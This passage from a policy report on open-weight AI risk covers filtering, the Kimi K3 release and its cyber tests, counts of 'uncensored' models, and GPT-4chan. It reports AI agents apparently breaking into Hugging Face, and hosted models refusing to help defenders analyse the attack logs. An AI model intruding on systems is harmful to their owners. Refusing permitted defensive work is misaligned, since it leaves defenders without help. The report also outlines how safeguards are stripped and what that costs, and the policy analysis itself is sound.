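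But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies by pasting a document into the conversation or connecting the model to a search engine. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to browse the web, and browsing was one of the two main reasons the misuse copy improved in biology. Filtering therefore protects most when an attacker has no other source for the missing knowledge.

A weaker form of filtering seems to have done little for gpt-oss. OpenAI removed text on especially hazardous subjects and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had not had the same cut, not to refuse, and found that their biology scores were similar. This is consistent with the 2025 experiment, since a model can probably learn most of a subject from half the available text. It suggests that developers must remove nearly all the relevant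 material to benefit from filtering, which Bengio and colleagues noted is difficult in datasets as large as those used to train leading models.

Filtering also failed in one test of a model trained on genetic sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a study of whether fine-tuning could restore knowledge that developers had filtered out of such models. Scale AI reported that restoring it in one model, Evo2-7B, took less than an hour on a single processor. The researchers also found traces of the missing knowledge before any fine-tuning. The model had apparently learned much of it from the remaining data.

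Some dangerous skills are too useful to remove. A developer can leave text about pathogens out of the training data and still sell a good assistant for office work, but a model that has never learned to find flaws in software will be a poor programmer. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering the data seems less effective against simple behaviour, such as producing offensive text, than against complex tasks such as weapons development.

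### What remained unsolved in 2026

Casper and colleagues concluded in 2026 that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. This applies to filtering too, because an attacker who has the filtered-out text can train the model on it. Filtering makes the attack harder, so fewer people can succeed. Nobody had shown how to keep it difficult for a well-funded group, or for everyone else once one person has published the modified weights.

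*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The taxonomy also argues that developers often fail to specify which attackers they are testing against, and that comparisons of marginal risk need an agreed baseline, which is hard to establish. Wallace and colleagues did describe their attacker, so readers could judge which attackers the results did not cover.

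None of these measures would stop someone from giving a model harmful goals. Filtering removes knowledge of particular subjects, but a model can deceive users or damage a company's computers using abilities that every useful model has. Even narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. A filtered model with a harmful goal would know less about pathogens, which could save many lives, but it could still write persuasive lies and working software.

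## Kimi K3 in 2026: a near-frontier model made public

OpenAI kept models stronger than gpt-oss for its paying customers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3, which was nearly as capable as the best models American companies were selling.

### From announcement to download

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Until then people could use the model only on Moonshot's machines, and within days the company ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers. It published the weights at midnight UTC on 27 July, according to Spheron, a company that rents out processors. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that Moonshot also released a technical report and some of its software for running large models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*,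 counted seven companies offering K3 that day through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price.

*Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI published with the weights, compares the model with two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5, against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.0 for Sol. It beat both on a test of web research but fell well behind both on research-level physics, with 23.4 against 28.6 and 32.3. Moonshot ran K3 at its maximum effort setting throughout. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought that the scores somewhat overstated the model's ability and that it was about six months behind the best closed models.

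Moonshot had a commercial reason to give the weights away. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing a model lets its developer use computing power other companies have already paid for (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot could still sell its own subscriptions and access to the model.

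Moonshot also wrote a licence to protect that business. The Kimi K3 License, which Hugging Face displays beside the files, lets anyone copy, modify, fine-tune and resell the model. A company that sells access to language models must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Very large products built on K3 must display its name. The licence's only rule on misuse is that users must obey applicable laws. That rule is unlikely to deter someone already planning a crime, so it mostly lets Moonshot show afterwards that it had prohibited illegal use.

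### What it takes to run K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion for each token. Most of the weights belong to groups called experts, and the model selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token. This greatly reduces computation but not memory use, because the whole model has to be loaded in case the next token uses different experts.

Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights stored in half a byte each. At that size, 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes because some parts of the model use two bytes per weight. This leaves little room to compress the file further. Runpod, another rental company, mentions a version rounded to about one bit per weight that still takes up 594 gigabytes, far more than any home graphics card holds.

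The cheapest standard arrangement is a single server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 processors, which have a combined 2,304 gigabytes of memory. Eight of the previous model, the B200, have 1,536 gigabytes, which is slightly too little. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a popular program for running models, therefore recommends 16 B200s. K3 also runs on older processors. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s the day after the release, at $64 an hour.

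Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for the eight-processor server, and Spheron advertised one in July for about $46.72. Downloading and loading the model takes about an hour, so a customer could have a private copy working for under $100. Running it all month would cost $34,000 to $52,000. One server suits a small team, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for a commercial service.

Hosted copies are far cheaper for occasional use, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, but the host can see a customer's requests and close the account. On a rented server, the customer controls the software and the data, so the rental company is unlikely to notice what the model is doing.

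### What it takes to change K3

The cheap way to fine-tune a model this large is to leave its weights unchanged and train an adapter, a set of extra numbers that adjusts their output and takes up only megabytes. Fireworks offers this as a hosted service, and its *Make Kimi K3 Yours* lists a small run at about $65 and 30 to 60 minutes. Customers have to request access and train on Fireworks' machines, so the company could turn away someone with an obviously harmful project. Runpod lists fine-tuning as a use for its rented servers, where nobody would review the project. Training needs more working memory than running the model, so this could take several servers.

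Fireworks recommends adapters for changing a model's behaviour and style, and full training for broad or really new skills. By that guidance, an adapter could probably stop K3 from refusing requests, but teaching it an unfamiliar specialist subject might require retraining all the weights.

Full retraining is much harder. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, did it. During training, each weight takes up two bytes on the processors, or 5.6 terabytes in all. The training program originally needed another 12 bytes of ordinary memory per weight, which the engineers cut to about eight. A saved copy of an unfinished run fills about 28 terabytes. The program also kept using old copies of certain weights after training had changed them, which silently corrupted the model's output until the engineers found the error. Once the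 system worked, they trained a coding agent on a difficult task in less than a day.

They do not give the total number of processors. Fireworks fully trains an earlier Kimi model with one trillion weights on 64 B200s, and scaling that memory up to 2.8 trillion weights gives a rough estimate of about 120 B300s, or 15 servers.

| Task | Hardware | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Use a hosted copy | None | $3 per million tokens read, $15 per million written |
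| Run a private copy | 8 B300s or 32 H100s | $47 to $72 an hour |
| Train a small adapter on a hosted service | None | $65 for a small run |
| Retrain all the weights | About 120 B300s (estimate) | $700 to $1,100 an hour |

An individual with a credit card can run K3, and one with some programming experience can probably adapt it. Full retraining costs $17,000 to $26,000 a day, which a start-up, a well-funded criminal group or almost any state could afford. They would have more trouble finding engineers who could make the run succeed, although each team that publishes its methods, as Feng and Bertoncini did, makes the work easier for the next.

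### The British and American assessment

Two government bodies, the UK's Artificial Intelligence Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills and published their findings on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

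ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that had been the best open-weight model at hacking until then. But K3 didn't reach the final stage in any task, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

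The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

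These results are somewhat reassuring about the release. K3 was clearly worse than models American companies were already selling. Its failure to complete the final stage of ExploitBench also matters a great deal, because an attacker who can only crash a browser does not control the computer. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in, which is much easier than breaking into a bank.

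The results are less reassuring for those small networks. At the hosts' prices, 100 million tokens cost between $300 and $1,500, depending on how many the model reads and how many it writes. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a complete attack on a network like this one costs $3,000 to $15,000 on average and needs no skilled labour once the attacker is inside. The success rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with a rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

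The testers compared K3 with American models whose safeguards they had switched off to measure the models' full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3 is weaker but would carry out a criminal's requests. To use a hosted American model, he would have to get around its safeguards, and its owner might be monitoring him. The assessment did not measure which would be more useful to him.

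AISI and CAISI had only a few days with a hosted version of K3, and they called their work preliminary. Their tests did not cover biology or what K3 could do after further training. Wallace and colleagues had examined the effects of further training on gpt-oss by training it for misuse before OpenAI released it.

### What more training added

Three months later, Moonshot supplied part of the missing evidence with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a much larger amount of further training across hundreds of kinds of task. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. The download is the same size as K3's and runs on the same server.

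The new model was closer to the frontier than K3 had been. It scored 55 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked higher, at 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53.

Moonshot also said it had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the published version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

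The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the published version kept most of the improvement over K3. Skill at finding and using software flaws comes largely from skill at programming, which Moonshot had good reason to improve. The published version scored a little below the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so the release passed the marginal-risk test that OpenAI had applied to gpt-oss. But it was still far better at hacking than the model that had worried people in July.

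The July assessment measured only what K3's weights could do before further training. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from those same weights, which anyone had been able to download since 27 July, and its additional training raised the score on a similar kind of task from 33.3% to 90.5%. An outside group would need money, engineers and a large supply of practice problems to get the same result, though it could concentrate on hacking and ignore the other subjects Moonshot covered.

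### The case for open weights that July

K3 was released during a debate in Washington over Chinese open-weight models. Administration officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on these models to punish their developers for distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning the government against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Several signatories had something to gain, since Nvidia sells the processors that run such models, and both Nvidia and Meta publish their own models. But many smaller firms depend on open weights as customers, and they also have a real interest in cheap, adaptable models.

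Tech Policy Press published a more limited defence. It agreed with the letter that a ban would be a terrible idea, because open weights promote competition and let businesses adapt models to special uses. But it argued that the campaign went too far if it meant to exempt open models from rules on reducing risk, since ordinary use of both open and closed models carries foreseeable dangers. Developers would have to test their models before publication, because they could not comply with such rules afterwards.

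Advocates of public weights got their best example when intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 July. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reports that the intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI did not tell Hugging Face this for ten days. Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus to analyse the logs of the attack, but the models refused. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, whose weights were public, and it analysed the logs.

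The refusal happened because attack logs are full of attack code, and a filter that blocks such code will also block some of the people trying to clean up after an attack. As thezvi pointed out, a company that must block every dangerous request will also reject some harmless ones. This can leave a defender without help in the middle of an emergency. A supplier's filter cannot block an open-weight model running on the defender's own machines, and the logs can stay on site. The intrusion also weakens the assumption that keeping weights private keeps the public safe, since closed models apparently carried it out.

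The incident is weaker evidence for releasing K3. Hugging Face already had what it needed in GLM-5.2, which had been public since June, so the case for releasing a later, stronger model would have to rest on defensive work that GLM-5.2 could not do. Developers of closed models could also meet much of the need by giving security teams a version with fewer filters, provided they verified the teams before the emergency and included small organisations.

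*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argued that restricting one model does not contain its abilities. Anthropic had given its Mythos model to a few chosen organisations so that they could repair software before attackers caught up. Within weeks, two security firms reported comparable results on the same software from older open-weight models working in parallel. But those models were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than starting from nothing. On The Last Ones, a test in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish, the differences between GLM-5.2, K3 and the best closed models were large. Many weaker models may therefore be able to replace a strong one for finding flaws but not for carrying out an attack.

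R Street's other argument concerned reliability. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A hospital in Nairobi or a software firm in São Paulo that relied on Fable 5 would have had good reason to prefer a model that nobody in Washington could turn off. Just Security added in August that most governments and universities will never have the money to build such a model themselves.

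### One company decided for everyone

Even someone who accepts these benefits can object to how the decision was made. Moonshot chose the date and the licence. According to thezvi, it did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review. Its announcement contained almost nothing about risks. AISI and CAISI could publish their findings but had no power to delay the release. The small companies whose networks K3 might be able to attack had no part in the decision either.

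Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had moved to OpenAI, thought models like K3 would make the world slightly more dangerous, though not enough for most people to notice. thezvi expected a small rise in ordinary trouble, with about a 10% chance that people would regret the release and about a 2% chance that it was a serious mistake. A reasonable person could accept a 10% risk of regret in return for what K3 offered, but the risk recurs with each new model. If five releases each carried an independent 10% chance of regret, the chance of regretting at least one would be 41%, and each release would require only one developer's decision.

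Moonshot also does not fit the unilateralist's curse well. Bostrom and colleagues assumed agents who all want the common good, but Moonshot also wanted customers. The Chinese government could presumably have stopped the release, and Ball was surprised that it did not. He attributed this mostly to Chinese leaders' failure to see how powerful the models were becoming. If he was right, the curse may fit Beijing's decision better than Moonshot's, because Beijing would have misjudged a danger it had strong reason to avoid.

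Defenders can answer that Moonshot would have achieved little by withholding K3. By September another Chinese company, Zhipu, had published a model better at hacking than K3, so withholding K3 in July would have kept abilities like these from the public for two months at most. This is a strong argument about K3's effects, but Zhipu could have used it to excuse its own release.

The June shutdown shows that a government can also make a bad decision for everyone. Foreign customers had no more say in the Commerce Department's order than the public had in Moonshot's release. Unlike the release, though, the order could be reversed, and Anthropic switched its models back on.

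### The American response

In late September, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks if governments apply them at the right points. An export control works only on something that a seller still holds. The June order could stop access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic ran the model. Controls on processors can slow the training of the next Chinese model and make K3 more expensive to run in covered countries. They do not remove existing copies, which people can run on older chips or on rented machines in another country. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that even controls on processors can be evaded.

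The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report in November, after a seven-month investigation. The report compared Chinese AI models with the Huawei telephone equipment that Congress had paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The committees conceded that models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

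The committees also described an attack in late September and early October, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is much stronger evidence of harm than anyone had for GPT-2 or LLaMA. But it does not involve K3, and an attacker might have used the same model through a hosting service, so it is unclear how much publishing the weights contributed.

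Their recommendations include finding out which models American organisations are running, sharing information about threats, and punishing companies that copy American models illicitly. An inventory would help cooperative businesses find K3 in their products and replace it, but it would not uncover copies that their owners wanted to hide. The first recommendation is to build an American alternative, and the committees complained that the country had no competitive open-weight model. If an American company publishes one, customers will have a supplier that the US government trusts, but nobody will be able to recall those weights either.

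The Trump administration was considering a milder measure, which would make American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report of 20 November, says officials hoped this would discourage use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Airbnb, which the plan would affect, said it ran its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. Disclosure might persuade such a company to switch, leaving fewer copies in legitimate use, but the requirement would not apply to private individuals, foreign organisations or criminals. Harsher measures had not stopped publication either. Zhipu published the weights of its latest model even though, as the House Homeland Security Committee noted, it was on the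 Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. The weights of K3.1 Pro had been public for about two weeks by the date of the Reuters report.

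## Copies with safeguards removed, 2024 to 2026

The House committees thought that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model would cost a few thousand dollars. Most people who want a model without safeguards can get one for free, because someone else has already modified one and published it. These copies, which their makers usually call "uncensored", are now common enough for researchers to count. The AI security company 10a Labs published the most detailed count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in September 2026. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

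### What 10a Labs counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with such models, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It found 17,727 repositories, pages that each hold a model's files or a dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360. Of these, 3,471 were original modified models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 were compressed re-uploads. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 collections of training data.

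At least 1,055 accounts had produced originals. Of these, 61% published a single model, while the 22 busiest made 31% of the total. At least 1,011 accounts re-uploaded compressed versions, but only about a quarter of the producers did so. Three accounts made 52% of the re-uploads. The largest, with 2,905, takes public requests and describes itself as a team. The third-largest belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, so some of the spread is a by-product of a general service that compresses models for people to run at home.

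The originals had 2.4 compressed re-uploads each on average. Other accounts had made about 1,800 re-uploads of one producer's 192 models, an average of more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The study also counts accounts rather than people, and a team may share one account while one person may run several. It covers only public pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, so it misses anyone who alters a model for private use. The number of people who have removed a model's safeguards is therefore probably well above 1,055, even if GPT-5 mislabelled some of the models.

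The models were mostly small. Those with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on an ordinary laptop or graphics card, made up 41% of the entries. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as the largest of these. A small model that never refuses may still lack the knowledge to help with difficult tasks, so the number of entries is better evidence of how many people will alter a model than of how much dangerous ability is in circulation.

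Western models, mainly Meta's Llama family, were the starting point for 57% of the entries and Chinese models for 38%. The Chinese share of new entries rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the rise to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese models in general. Officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese models, but these would still have left modifiers many other models to start from.

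### After an easier tool appeared

Until late 2025, according to 10a Labs, people needed a working knowledge of a language model's internals to remove its safeguards. Then a programmer released a free tool that did this with one command. The head of an AI security firm, quoted in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, said the work had once required a senior data scientist and now required a laptop costing about $400.

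The release works as a natural experiment because it lowered the skill needed to alter a model on a known date, while the websites and most of the available models stayed the same. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November.

| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New original models a month | About 89 | About 338 |
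| Known producers by the end of the period | About 640 | Over 1,055 |
| New producers a month | About 29 | About 92 |

The last row is the fairest measure of how many people began producing these copies, because a running total of producers can only rise. By that measure, new producers appeared about three times as fast as before.

This comparison has no control group, and output might have grown without the tool. The figure of 89 is an average over 22 months, so it doesn't show any growth during that period. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 42 new uncensored models of all kinds, including compressed ones, in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

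In November, the 132 models made with the tool were 55.5% of that month's originals. People made about 106 by other means, slightly more than the earlier average, so the tool seems to have added to the older methods' output instead of replacing it. In early 2026 the tool still accounted for 54% of new originals. If that share held throughout, it produced about 183 of the 338 models a month, or roughly three-quarters of the increase. Its true share of the increase could be higher, because 10a Labs could not identify the method behind many of the other models, or lower, because some of the tool's users would have made models without it.

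People who used the tool were also more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

Danger doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people modifying models, because one altered copy can serve everyone who wants that model. Having more people do this mainly means that new models are altered sooner and that users no longer depend on any particular supplier. Removing refusals doesn't add knowledge or skills to a model, and training harmful goals into one is a separate task. But with a capable model, removing refusals can be enough to increase the danger. It accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in Wallace and colleagues' biology tests.

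### What people built with the copies

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. About 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. Another 92 were for erotic role-play or stories, and nine were dedicated malware generators. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that covered hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards.

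The study classed all the others as "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless programs, so it cannot show how many of the 1,643 are harmless. A published program is also not evidence of a crime. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each, and many may never have had a user besides their author.

Human reviewers reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues examined 229 such applications on GitHub and judged that 14 of them, or 6%, were built for malicious services. Eleven were for role-play and three for storytelling with adult or offensive content, including one that imitated Hitler. None was for hacking. The two studies differ in their dates, definitions and judges, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate.

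Lin and colleagues found more serious uses away from GitHub. They identified 52 websites running on uncensored models. Ten of the sites offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and journalists had found prompts describing child sexual abuse on it. Thirty-two listings on three underground forums mentioned uncensored models, and in some of them experienced users taught others to set up their own. NPR described a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. Such reports are mostly anecdotes, because nobody can monitor a model on a private machine.

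People created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the easier tool existed, so the tool does not explain it. 10a Labs connects the growth with Ollama, a program for running models at home, which appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications. One family of uncensored models, available in Ollama by default, is used in 30% of the applications. Programmers evidently choose a model that is easy to install, so thousands of additional copies may have changed little for them.

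### Two earlier counts

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, similarly searched Hugging Face and, like Lin and colleagues, ran some of the models to check whether their labels were accurate.

| Study | Data collected up to | Repositories found | Compressed copies | Models run as a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 75% | 84 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | About half | 20 |
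| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 66% | None |

The totals do not form a trend, because each study used different criteria for which models to count. Lin and colleagues included models that had never had safeguards, such as an early Mistral model with almost 20 million downloads. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also appears on pages of models that nobody altered to stop refusing. All three studies found thousands of copies, most of them compressed or full-size versions of a few popular model families. The studies agree more closely on who makes the copies, as a handful of accounts dominate in both studies that examined accounts.

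Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests, such as one for a script to defraud elderly people, to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary ones. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. GPT-5 scored the answers, and its scores matched Sokhansanj's own on 99% of a sample of 300. Lin and colleagues, using different requests, measured compliance rates of 69% for uncensored models and 23% for the others. "Uncensored" is therefore a fair description of most of these models, although many still refuse some requests. Both tests mainly measured whether a model would give a harmful answer, not whether the instructions in the answer would work.

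Sokhansanj found that the 8,608 repositories made up less than half a percent of everything on Hugging Face and had 43 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than the 38 million of one popular Qwen model. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of those downloads. Compressed copies made up nearly half of the repositories but only about 10% of the downloads, which casts some doubt on 10a Labs' emphasis on re-uploaders. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, though. A rented server may download the same full-size file every time it starts, while a hobbyist may download a compressed one once and use it for a year.

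### Why people want them

Many people use models with their safeguards removed for ordinary reasons. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models at home. Members called the filters on commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used uncensored models to write horror stories and for erotic role-play, and some defended the role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography.

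Other reasons apply to any model that runs at home, with or without safeguards. Members wanted to keep private data off company servers, including one who used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' confidentiality. Some had seen a hosted model change without warning and break their work. One calculated that processing a large batch of text cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service.

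Professionals also have uses for a model that does not refuse. Security researchers need to reproduce attacks, and a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre told NPR that police might use one to simulate a terrorist plot. The July intrusion at Hugging Face is a weaker example, because GLM-5.2, the model used to analyse the logs, was not an uncensored copy.

The tool's developer objects to safeguards on principle. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that unrestricted models must not belong only to the powerful. This is a serious argument about who should set the limits on a novelist's or researcher's work, but it is less persuasive for ransomware, where the limits protect third parties who have no say in which model an attacker uses.

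Lee and colleagues' findings make it implausible that most users are criminals, although people who discuss their hobby on Reddit are not a representative sample of everyone who downloads these models, and those with criminal plans have little reason to announce them. The study also found that members saw little risk in misuse because they believed bad actors would exist whatever models were available, but this reasoning overlooks people who would do harm only if it were easy.

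### What removal by hosts achieves

Hugging Face does not ban models simply for being uncensored. Its policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lets it act immediately against content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". A model that answers every request may not be "designed" for that. Lin and colleagues reported that Hugging Face waited for users' complaints instead of searching for violations, and that only 17% of the models they identified carried its warning label for adult or sensitive content.

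In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's newer model. The altered version's maker had openly marketed it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same account still offered another altered GLM-5.3 a month later, under a less explicit name. Other accounts still advertised models for offensive hacking, and one claimed to have tested its model by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the rest. If it based the decision on the name, makers can avoid removal by choosing a less explicit one.

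Removing an entire account also has limited effect. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest re-uploader's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. The study does not establish whether the site or the owner deleted them. The account had published 936 compressed re-uploads, 11% of the total, of models whose originals were on other people's accounts. According to 10a Labs, people had already copied the re-uploads and the copies remain in circulation, though it does not report how many.

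Even a diligent host would struggle to remove so many duplicates. If a model exists as one original and three re-uploads, and the host has an 80% chance of finding and removing each, it has only a 41% chance of removing all four. Copies also spread to other hosts. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other sites.

A case involving image generators suggests that removing models still reduces their supply. In May 2025, Civitai changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people, many of which had been used for pornography. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. At least nine in ten were therefore missing from that collection, though some may have survived elsewhere. Having fewer copies on well-known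 sites helps the people imitated somewhat, even if the remaining copies never disappear.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker. He said determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the finished models to everybody. Easier tools reduce this difference, because someone who cannot find an altered copy can download the official model and make one. The tool's developer told NPR he was working to keep it available if hosts began removing the models it produces.

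Members of r/LocalLLaMA also objected that if trusted sites stopped hosting such models, people would turn to anonymous torrents, which might contain malicious software. This danger is real, but hosts could reduce it by continuing to offer general-purpose uncensored models while removing those that their makers sell as weapons.

Removal may matter more for large models, because they are more dangerous and fewer people have the equipment to alter one themselves. In tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request in a separate set. By 11 November, about a week after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Hugging Face account was advertising an "unrestricted" version.

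Customers may not need to download such a model. SC Media reported in September that a company had begun selling access to altered models, including GLM-5.3, through a web browser. The company's co-founder said defenders needed them to imitate attackers. Customers don't need a server or the skill to change a model, but the company can still refuse to serve them.

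## Models deliberately given harmful aims

People who remove a model's refusals usually want it to follow instructions, so any harm depends on what its users ask for. Since 2022, a few people have gone further and trained or instructed a model to be hateful or destructive, some as a stunt and some as research.

### What "harmful aims" can mean

A model can obey a harmful order, as when a fraudster asks an uncensored copy to write a phishing email. It can also have harmful goals of its own, because someone trained it to pursue them regardless of who is using it. A person who wants to replace humanity with AI could use either an obedient model or one trained to pursue that same goal.

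If a model only obeys its user, stopping that user stops the harm. But if someone has trained harmful goals into a model and published it, the people running it may be innocent customers who thought they were downloading an ordinary model.

Researchers call trained-in goals of this kind "misaligned", but define the word differently. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contrasts Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, with Joe Carlsmith, whose definition requires unintended behaviour caused by problems with a system's objectives. By Ngo and Bales's definition, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The goals that matter for public weights are those that would seriously harm people if pursued.

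### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, nine months before LLaMA leaked, the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a version of GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI, that he had fine-tuned on posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for racism and conspiracy theories. He called it the most horrible model on the internet. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, put the training data at 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Kilcher used a dataset that other researchers had already published.

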